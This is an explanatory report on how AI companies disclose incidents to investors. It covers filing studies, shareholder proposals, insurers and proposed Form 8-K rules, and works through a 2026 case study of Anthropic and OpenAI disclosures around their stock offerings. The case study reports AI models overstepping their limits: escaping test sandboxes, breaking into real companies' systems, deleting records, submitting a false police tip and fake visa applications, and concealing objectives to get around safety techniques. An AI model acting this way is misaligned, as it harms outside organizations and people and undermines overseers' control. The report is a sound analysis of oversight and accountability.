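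The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences in the kinds of incidents they have don't fully explain it. Alphabet had already warned about the relevant risk in 66 percent of its system failures and in none of its harms to society, and Microsoft's figures were 60 percent and zero. The 2 percent figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of harms to society fell from 98 percent to 58 percent. But the broad categories seem too generous, because under them a company that had warned about inaccurate chatbots received credit for warning about damage to the whole news system.

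Tesla had warned about the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, mostly because its filings have long described crashes involving its driver-assistance software. Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150 incidents (5 percent) and Apple before 12 of its 72 (17 percent). The researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies, especially where AI is not the main business. This fits the earlier calculation that a $100 million loss matters little to the largest companies.

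The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies were mostly adding general warnings after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the drop overstates any improvement in candor. Incidents without a matching warning stayed at about 25 to 35 a quarter, while those with one rose from about 20 to about 70. Of the 972 times a company started warning about a new type of risk, only 6 percent came within a year after it had an incident of that type.

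Companies rarely rewrote a warning to reflect an incident, either. In 88 percent of the 845 cases where a company had warned of the risk all along, it left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that risk. In January 2026, for example, Meta warned investors about attacks on its AI agents. In April, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Meta then revised the warning only in general terms. If the incident was material, which the study does not claim, such wording carries the legal risk that the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* cases exposed.

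An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, scoring 0.92 and 0.89, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A smaller Claude model repeated part of the work, but the comparison with a human is more reassuring because two models from one developer could easily make the same mistakes.

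The lenient matching is a larger concern. Microsoft received credit for warning about false answers from its Bing chatbot because the company had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Almost half of the matches the researchers checked rested on general sentences like this. A stricter test would have shown that companies had warned of fewer than half of the incidents.

### Whether companies mentioned the incident itself

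In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used a harder test, checking whether a reader could identify the particular incident in the company's filings. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, they matched 307 to 21 listed American companies. They fixed their main methods in advance, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

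| What the company's filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, for example by warning that a self-driving car might injure someone. In the rest, it matched only one of the two.

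Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had led to large costs or legal matters. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors disclosed two incidents at Cruise, its self-driving taxi company, one of them linked to a $478 million restructuring cost. The others were legal matters at Meta, Tesla and General Motors. Companies described none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

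Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, but seven cases are far too few to show whether companies mention severe incidents more often. The researchers could have reliably detected a difference only if the rate for severe incidents were about seven times as high. They were also unsure what to count as a legal matter, since a second coder disagreed with all three original classifications in that category.

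The main result is better supported. Searching 24 months of filings instead of 12 did not change it, and a full reading of the filings for 40 of the other incidents found no missed disclosures. The D&O Diary suggests that AI disclosure may develop as cybersecurity disclosure did, with companies providing broader and more specific information over time. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign of this by 2026, as the share of incidents that companies disclosed had not risen.

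The two studies reached similar figures, 1.3 percent and 1.7 percent, for how often companies reported the incident itself. The studies are not fully independent, since both used the AI Incident Database and mostly covered incidents at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

### Incidents missing from both studies

Both studies start with incidents that someone, usually a journalist, had already made public, so an incident that a company kept hidden would not appear in either one. The databases can miss even incidents on the public record. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI systems, none of which was in the four incident databases the researchers checked.

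Neither study measured how long companies took to tell anyone about an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date a database gave for the incident. That gap includes the time it took for anyone to notice the harm and for journalists to report it, so a company might have known about the harm for all, some or none of that time.

Neither study found that any company broke the law by staying silent. An incident may have been immaterial, or investors may have already known about it from the news. The researchers did not try to decide which omissions mattered. They also searched only securities filings, so a company that described an incident only on its website or in a call with investors would count as silent.

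The studies also provide almost no evidence about pressure from funders. Neither compared companies that were raising money with companies that were not, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay for most of their investments out of their profits. Tesla, which sold new shares several times between 2016 and 2020, had the best record of warning about its risks. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies raising money keep quiet, because car crashes lead to so many lawsuits that Tesla's lawyers would probably have wanted the warnings anyway.

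Private companies do not file annual reports, so the companies with the strongest reasons to worry about funders are mostly missing from these comparisons. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents for this reason. In the larger study, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the most frequently named. Anthropic will now have to file annual reports, so researchers will be able to compare what it discloses as a listed company with the incidents in the databases.

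### How share prices react

Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, according to a brief summary by Allmendinger and colleagues. If this is because investors forgive incidents they were warned about, managers have less reason to fear disclosure. But investors may have already lowered the share price to allow for the risk, in which case the warning spread the loss over time without making it smaller. The companies that warn most, such as Tesla, may also have familiar kinds of incidents that surprise nobody. The finding is about warnings issued before an incident, so it doesn't show how the share price would react if a company reported an incident promptly.

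There is little good evidence on how far an AI incident lowers a share price. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term loss of 21 percent, much larger than the falls of 0.3 to 4.8 percent that Amir, Levi and Livne found after cyberattacks. Shares across the financial industry fell by only 0.13 percent over three days. The 21 percent average comes from just five American financial companies, so one or two extreme cases could have dominated it, and it would be unwise to apply the figure to an AI developer.

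Individual cases are hard to interpret as well. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have worried less about the mistake than about Google falling behind. If so, they were reacting to weak technology, and might not react the same way to a safety incident involving a very capable model.

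### Shareholder resolutions

Some shareholders have asked companies for more information about AI. An investor who has held at least $25,000 of a company's stock for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can generally put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The vote is usually advisory, but boards tend to take notice when a large minority supports a proposal. The table shows votes on AI proposals at five of the largest technology companies in 2023 and 2024.

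| Company and meeting | What the proposal requested | Approximate vote in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee to oversee AI risks | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
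| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

The votes at Meta and Alphabet understate other shareholders' interest. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, and Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled about 51 percent at Alphabet. If they voted against the proposals, more than 40 percent of the remaining votes at Meta and more than 35 percent at Alphabet were in favor. That would be close to the level of support at Apple, where no founder holds shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders could similarly defeat a proposal that most of its other shareholders supported.

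None of these proposals asked for a list of safety incidents. The ones about misinformation came closest, because they asked companies to assess harm to the public as well as to the business, and to report how well their countermeasures worked. Investors who want to know about escaped agents or deleted records would have to ask more directly. A proposal for a report on policies may win votes more easily, since shareholders might fear that a list of failures would lower the value of their shares.

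Companies can also keep some proposals off the ballot. SEC staff refused to support Apple's attempt to exclude the AI proposal in 2024. But for meetings between October 2025 and September 2026, the staff stopped giving their views on most such attempts, which left companies freer to decide for themselves. A shortage of AI proposals in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that shareholders had lost interest.

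Large shareholders can ask managers about incidents in private, but the SEC's Regulation FD limits what a listed company can tell them. The company cannot give material news to selected investors unless it also tells the public or the investors agree to keep the news confidential. Uber was a private company when it told SoftBank about its data breach before telling the victims. A listed company could do something similar under a confidentiality agreement, but the investor could not legally trade on the news.

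### Insurers

Insurers have a more immediate reason to ask about incidents, because they may have to pay for the next one. A company buying liability insurance normally has to answer questions about past claims and problems that might lead to new ones. If it hides a known incident, the insurer may be able to refuse payment or cancel the policy. Many policies also require prompt notice of anything likely to produce a claim. An AI developer could therefore tell its insurer about an incident months before it told the public, and the insurer would have no reason to publish it.

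In late 2025 the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An uninsured incident costs the company more, so it is more likely to matter to shareholders. But an insurer that excludes AI has less reason to ask how a customer's AI systems behave, and insurers are among the few outsiders with both a financial motive to ask and the power to insist on an answer.

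Directors and officers insurance often covers the cost of defending and settling shareholder lawsuits. Insurers therefore have reason to want a company's risk factors to be accurate, since a half-truth about an incident could cost them a great deal. They might charge more to a company that cannot explain how it records incidents. However, there is little public evidence of what insurers have demanded from AI developers, or that any developer has disclosed more as a result.

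### Whether companies should disclose harm to other people

Shareholders and insurers mostly ask about what an incident might cost the company, and American securities law has the same focus. Under double materiality, companies would also have to disclose how they affect other people, even when those effects cost the companies nothing. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use this approach, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI, and the EU has agreed to limit the rules to fairly large companies.

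Allmendinger and colleagues argue that their results support double materiality for AI. Companies rarely warn about harms to society, and their AI risk warnings often describe harm to themselves. Among 383 system failures and similar incidents whose risks companies had disclosed, the warnings in 245 cases named only the company as harmed. A reader of those warnings would learn that a faulty AI product might lead to fines and lost sales, but not whom it might injure.

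There is also some evidence that putting safety records in financial filings makes companies safer. Since 2010, American mining companies have had to include these records in their reports to the SEC. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) found that injuries then fell at their mines, compared with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. The records were already available elsewhere, so putting them in front of investors seems to have had an effect by itself. But mine injuries are much easier to count than the effects of disinformation, and companies could not easily dispute that one had happened.

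Critics of double materiality can argue that securities filings exist to inform investors, and that safety regulators should protect everyone else. Allmendinger and colleagues respond that Europe's AI law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to publish those reports, so the public may never learn enough to put pressure on a company. The complaint is fair, but governments could fix the problem by publishing the reports they receive, without changing what companies tell shareholders.

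Double materiality also leaves companies to judge which harms are important, and managers may judge in their own favor. In European sustainability reports, companies have been less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or customers. The AI study found much the same gap in American filings. A company that sees no financial risk in weakening independent news outlets might also conclude that its effect on them was small, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise.

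Regulators could instead make harm more expensive for the company that causes it. The European Commission can fine a very large online platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $24 billion, which few investors would ignore. A serious risk of such a fine would be material under the existing American test, so the company would have to consider it when writing its risk factors. But a larger fine also increases the cost of admitting to an incident that no outsider has noticed, and in Verrecchia's model, a higher cost of disclosure leads more companies to stay silent. Fines would therefore probably improve disclosure of known risks more than disclosure of secret incidents, unless the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for causing it.

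### An AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues want to add an AI item to Form 8-K, modeled on the four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents. This would be a narrower change because it would keep the existing materiality test. They also want annual reports to have a permanent section on AI, covering strategy, governance, risks and dependence on other companies' technology.

The SEC would first explain which incidents are material. Strauss and colleagues' examples include systematic model failures, major service outages, errors that force a company to compensate or help many customers, and loss of access to another company's model that the business depends on. In the invented case of the deleted records, a listed company would probably have to report the deletion if many customers had lost data, but not if only one had.

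A deadline would give managers less freedom to choose when to disclose an incident. In the earlier dilution example, the existing owners gained by keeping an incident quiet until the company had sold its shares. Under the proposed rule, a listed company would have only a few days to disclose an incident after deciding it was material. Managers who wanted to delay would have to argue that the incident was immaterial or take a long time to decide, as they can under the cybersecurity rule.

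The proposed item's main weakness is that it would apply to very few incidents. Zillow and General Motors reported theirs without it because the losses were too large to leave out. Most of the incidents in the two studies would probably remain unreported, as would an agent's harmless escape, which doesn't clearly fit any of the proposed examples. Supporters could answer that the rule is meant to inform investors, and that clearer guidance would still lead companies to report some incidents they now dismiss too easily. The proposal could therefore make financially important incidents public sooner, but it would not produce a general record of safety incidents.

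A broader rule would have a precedent in Form 8-K, which requires companies to report certain serious government orders on mine safety within four business days, whether or not they are material to investors. Congress required this in 2010, after an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people. A similar item for AI could list particular events that companies must report regardless of materiality, such as an agent's escape or a death linked to a chatbot. But the mining rule relies on orders from government inspectors, and AI developers have no equivalent inspectors to establish that an event occurred.

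Companies might also respond with vague reports that protect them from lawsuits. Earlier research found that companies that warned about cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. Allmendinger and colleagues note that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings regardless of their own exposure. A report of an actual event is harder to keep vague. But after the four-day rule took effect, several companies used the new item for incidents they had not found to be material, and in 2024 SEC staff asked them to report those elsewhere on the form.

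A national database could include some of the incidents that the new item would miss. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for one that companies could report to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Investors could use it if the government published the reports.

A new item on Form 8-K would not affect OpenAI while it remains private. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want to reverse parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay out of the public reporting system. Before that law, a company with more than $10 million in assets generally had to file public reports once 500 people held its shares. The law raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or expertise, and stopped counting employees who had received shares as pay. Companies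 can stay below the limit by having many investors buy through a single fund, which usually counts as one holder. Lowering the limit without changing how holders are counted might bring few AI developers into the reporting system.

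## How incidents were disclosed around the stock offerings of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems or misused those organizations' websites. Both companies had draft registration statements before the SEC at the time, so each had a financial stake in how investors reacted. For several of the incidents, enough dates are public to tell how long the company took to notice and how long it then took to tell anyone.

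Anthropic closed a $65 billion round on May 28 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation*. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The prospectus became public on October 26, and the shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic stated on the cover that some existing shareholders would sell alongside the company. Anyone about to sell loses more from bad news than someone who plans to keep their shares, so these shareholders had a direct interest in avoiding bad news that autumn.

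### The break-ins disclosed in July

OpenAI disclosed first, announcing on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) places the break-in around the same time as an Anthropic incident of July 18, so OpenAI probably disclosed it within a few weeks. An AI safety group later sued OpenAI over the break-in, the kind of consequence that makes lawyers wary of announcements.

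Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records, as described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by July 24 they had found three break-ins. On July 27 the company sent notices to the three affected organizations and to Irregular, the partner that had built the test environments. It published its account on July 30, while still trying to reach one of the three organizations.

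In each test, Anthropic asked a model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, a standard way to measure hacking ability. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional company's name, and continued after recognizing that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated business and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

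The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic gave only the month, so the discovery delay was between 85 and 114 days. The notification delay was three days for the affected organizations, including a weekend, and six days for the public. The discovery delay was much more serious for the victims than the notification delay, because a company whose passwords a model had taken in April would have had no reason to change them until late July.

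The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. This is the best evidence in the episode that managers published bad news they might have kept quiet. Complete secrecy would have been risky, since staff at Anthropic and Irregular knew what had happened, but Anthropic could have told only the victims. OpenAI may have had less choice, because Hugging Face had apparently noticed its intruder. Anthropic implied this when it listed its own victims' ignorance among the differences between the two companies' cases.

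In its July account, Anthropic presented the incidents fairly favorably. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what a test allowed in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in July. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the incident revealed about the model's alignment. Anthropic published it on October 23, 80 days after the institute's report and three days before the public prospectus. The institute released a second report at the same time, so Anthropic probably did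 not choose the date alone.

### A fourth break-in and a harsher account

In August, while gathering records for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic's staff found a set of test runs that the July search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, at least six months earlier. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

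Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an earlier long post published on August 31, discussed the three break-ins and the British test but not the January incident. Staff had at least found the overlooked runs by then, but they may not have finished checking them or may have wanted to notify the victims first. If managers already knew about the fourth break-in, the post left readers with an incomplete count for nine days. This made little difference to buyers of the stock, because trading was still more than two months away.

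The September assessment also withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing. When staff reran the research model from various points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had mentioned access to several hundred database rows but no deletion.

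Anthropic blamed the weaknesses of its first analysis on its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible for an account published a week after the search began. Fast disclosure produces mistakes, and those that flatter the company look like spin. But a company concerned only with protecting its offering would hardly have volunteered the correction seven weeks before it published its prospectus. Its lawyers may have encouraged the correction, since repeating the July version to buyers of shares would have been legally risky.

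The August post contains some evidence about whether Anthropic had neglected safety to please investors. In April, before Anthropic found any of the break-ins, it began a companywide effort to improve security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing work on most new features. A company anxious to impress investors before a $65 billion round would more likely have kept those engineers on new features. But Anthropic admitted that the effort had overlooked testing, above all testing by outside partners. Staff had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. This explains why the break-ins took so long to discover, but it looks more like an oversight than a decision to save money.

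### The false murder tip

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were less serious, but officials criticized the company more harshly for them. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia Police Department website. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The department treated the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators.

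Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's account in ABC News, its instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. It is therefore debatable whether the model broke a limit Anthropic had set, and a company with a narrow definition of an incident could have left the tip out of its count.

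Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its AI model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company told the police 9 days later, on October 7, and met with them the next day. It published its report on October 9, which was 11 days after the discovery.

The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, but for the first 72 Anthropic did not know there was anything to report. The police had good reason to complain about both the slow detection and the slow reporting, since a false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. But managers could have been holding back news only during the last nine days.

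Those nine days were still three times as long as Anthropic took to notify victims in July. This time it had more organizations to contact, including federal, state and local agencies, and the matter was less urgent because the activity had stopped. The public filing was also only weeks away. Any of these could explain the slower pace.

The search had taken much longer. Syzov (2026) reported in a Ukrainian article, *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, that the October cases came from a review that began in July. If this was the review that started on July 23, staff took 67 days to find a tip that the model had sent five days before they began. The first search covered only hacking tests, which would explain why it missed a task on ordinary web pages.

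Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the October cases into four kinds of behavior, such as submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The company did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

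Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic had contacted the State Department on October 8 about 20 false visa applications. One of its models had submitted the first in May and the other 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. A White House task force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and warned all AI developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force did not specify a penalty, and its warning does not settle whether any statute required a report.

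Anthropic released its account late on a Friday, when companies traditionally release bad news, but the timing could not have hidden much because the Philadelphia police spoke publicly the same day. Once a company has told a government agency about an incident, it no longer controls when the public hears about it. That may be why Anthropic published just two days after telling the police.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House for a meeting on AI on September 29, the day after the company found the tip. Leaders of the big developers signed an agreement that month to police themselves. There is no evidence that Amodei knew about the tip by then. But if anyone at Anthropic did want to wait, concern about the White House's reaction is as likely a reason as the stock offering.

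### The incidents beside the fundraising calendar

The table sets Anthropic's own incidents against its fundraising.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Told those affected | Told the public | Fundraising between the event and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during hacking tests | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | $65 billion round (May 28), draft filing (June 1) |
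| Fourth break-in | January | August or early September | By September 9 | September 9 | $65 billion round, draft filing |
| False murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | None, but the SEC was reviewing the draft |
| False visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | Draft filing, and possibly the $65 billion round |

Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May, after the January break-in and at least one of the others. They did not know about these incidents. Anthropic says it did not know either, and if that is true, its managers could not have timed the news to suit the funding round.

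A security breach in the spring fits the suspicion of delay better. In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors at companies that label its data had used its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Managers knew about the breach before the May round closed, and the company described it in a risk report in August. The breach involved people misusing the models rather than an AI system exceeding its limits.

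If the public first heard about the breach in August, the notification delay was between three and five months, and both the funding round and the draft filing happened during that time. The new investors had bought about 6.7 percent of Anthropic, so by the earlier dilution formula, a hidden problem that lowered the company's value by 1 percent would have cost them about $650 million.

There is no sign that the breach was that costly. The contractors did not take model weights or reach customer data, and the investors may have heard about it privately. Anthropic also publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so an April event could easily appear in August without anyone having held it back. The case still shows that a regular reporting schedule can delay bad news until after a funding round.

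### What the prospectus told buyers

Anthropic's prospectus was unusually frank about danger in general. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists within the company. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

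A buyer cannot learn from any of this how often the company's test environments fail. A more relevant passage covers Anthropic's internal use of its models, which write much of its code and do a growing share of its research. Anthropic says in the filing that misaligned behavior in this work "could" introduce vulnerabilities or "result in models operating outside of our intended controls".

By October 26, however, Anthropic had published several accounts of models doing roughly that, and the title of its October 9 report refers to internal use. In another passage Nolan quotes, the prospectus says bad actors "have already" carried out prominent cyberattacks with AI. The quoted warnings thus describe misconduct by other people as something that has happened, but misconduct by Anthropic's own models only as something that could happen.

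In the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* cases, the Ninth Circuit held that a warning of this kind may mislead investors if the company knows the event has already happened. Anthropic would have good answers to such a claim. A court would read the warning alongside the rest of the prospectus, and a clear description of the break-ins elsewhere in it would probably defeat the claim. Anthropic had also published detailed accounts of the break-ins itself, so investors already had the facts from the company. Alphabet, by contrast, was accused of hiding its bug, and newspapers had reported the misuse of Facebook's data.

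Anthropic could also argue that the break-ins were immaterial, since nobody has reported that they cost it much. But safety is part of what the company offers investors. The cover of the prospectus describes the company's structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Shareholders could use such statements as evidence of materiality, as Alphabet's shareholders did with that company's remarks about trust.

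The incidents also weaken any claim that Anthropic's testing keeps its models under control. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. A buyer who read only general warnings would miss that admission, which is probably more informative about the company's safety work than the break-ins themselves.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. On August 18, it had announced a pause that covered only some training.

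A pause like this is expensive. At an even rate of spending, OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion for the year comes to about $1.4 billion over 11 days. OpenAI was also trying to complete its funding round that fall. An investor might have taken the pause as a sign of a serious problem or as proof that the company would stop when it had to. Public information does not show what OpenAI told prospective investors about the pause, or when.

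Pressure to keep going doesn't easily explain OpenAI's pause. The pause also weakens the assumption that safety news always hurts fundraising. Altman had cited safety in September as a reason not to list that year, and a company that gives such a reason has something to gain from being seen to act on it.

### Why the news came when it did

OpenAI's disclosure best explains when Anthropic started looking. Anthropic gives this reason itself, and the dates fit. The search began two days after OpenAI's announcement but 52 days after Anthropic submitted its draft to the SEC. If the offering had prompted the search, the company's lawyers and bankers would probably have wanted the results before June. The later discoveries also trace back to July. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing records for METR's investigation of the first three, and the review it began that month led to the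 murder tip.

This fits the theory of unraveling fairly well. After OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped, investors had more reason to suspect similar incidents at other developers, so silence would have looked worse. Anthropic also urged its competitors to search their own records, which made it more awkward for them to say nothing. Disclosing second helped Anthropic because it could point out that OpenAI's models had exploited a flaw to get out, while its own had used access that was already open.

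Fear of liability explains the later disclosures better than it explains the first. The strict liability rules for public offerings gave Anthropic and its banks good reason to disclose known problems beforehand. Anthropic published every incident in the table at least 17 days before the prospectus and 41 days before the shares began trading. It also corrected its July account and released its assessment of the British test before the public filing.

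They would have been unlikely to insist on publishing the murder tip, though, because it was trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The police and the White House probably had more influence on that disclosure. Anthropic had also announced in September that it was setting up a regular process for reporting on its models' behavior. The coming offering may have been part of the reason, but the company presented the process as a response to the break-ins.

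The view that the offering encouraged delay has less support. The contractor breach appeared in a public report only after the May round, the August 31 post did not mention the fourth break-in, and the police did not hear about the tip for nine days, but each of these has an ordinary explanation. Managers who cared only about the share price would have tried to hold the news until after November 19, and Anthropic published all the incidents in the table well before then. This argument is limited because the table would not include an incident that the company found and successfully hid.

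Some of the overlap between incidents and fundraising was bound to happen. From May 28 to November 19, Anthropic was always either closing a funding round or preparing to sell shares, so any incident it found in that time would have come close to a financial milestone. Developers were also giving more freedom to more capable models, which would have produced more incidents in 2026 even without a stock offering. Syzov describes similar cases at OpenAI, whose agents had worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell shares, also had an incident to report that summer.

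Anthropic's disclosures over the next year could help separate these explanations. If it reveals incidents that it had found before November 19, the case for deliberate delay will be much stronger. If it keeps publishing small failures as readily as it did in October, liability for the prospectus will look less important, because that liability covers only what the registration statement said when it took effect.

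## Why employees may stay silent, and what protects those who speak

Employees usually hear of an incident before any investor, regulator or customer does, as Anthropic's employees did with the July break-ins. Whether outsiders learn of it can depend on an employee's willingness to talk and the consequences they would face for talking.

### Pay in shares

AI developers typically pay their employees partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's own, in stages, usually over four years. Someone who leaves early keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. New employees often have to stay for a minimum period before any shares vest. At Anthropic the period is six months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

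Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company normally decides when employees can sell and how much. It may arrange an occasional tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in some tender offers but had limited former employees to $2 million. OpenAI then said it would treat both groups alike. A company with this much discretion can punish former employees by restricting their sales, even if it doesn't cancel their shares.

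A stock offering gradually loosens the company's control. Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a set period. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that employees, former employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on Anthropic's first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. The lock-up on about 1.3 billion more shares, held by various existing shareholders, ends in four batches between December 15 and February 2.

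An employee who learned of a serious incident in early December might therefore prefer that the public not hear about it before December 15. But insider trading law would forbid that employee to sell while the incident was material and still secret, so someone in that position who wants to sell has some reason to hope the company discloses it, even though the price may fall.

Employees who have sold their shares can better afford to lose their jobs for speaking up. According to Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, the IPO was about to make many of the company's staff millionaires. If money has been keeping them quiet, more of them should speak up in 2027 as the lock-ups on their shares end.

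### What a report could cost

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company earns $300,000 a year and has a four-year grant of shares worth $4 million. After two years, half the shares have vested. The engineer is thinking of reporting a safety incident that managers have kept quiet.

| What happens after the report | Cost to the engineer |
|---|---|
| The company's value falls by 1 percent, and the engineer keeps the job | $40,000 |
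| The company's value falls by 5 percent, and the engineer keeps the job | $200,000 |
| The company fires the engineer, who keeps the vested shares | $2 million in unvested shares, plus salary until the next job |
| The company fires the engineer and cancels the vested shares too | $4 million in shares, plus salary until the next job |

Even a one-in-four chance of dismissal would cost the engineer $500,000 in shares on average, more than twice the loss from a 5 percent fall in the company's value. A new employer would probably replace some of that, since AI researchers are in demand. Still, fear of losing the shares seems a stronger reason for silence than fear of a lower share price.

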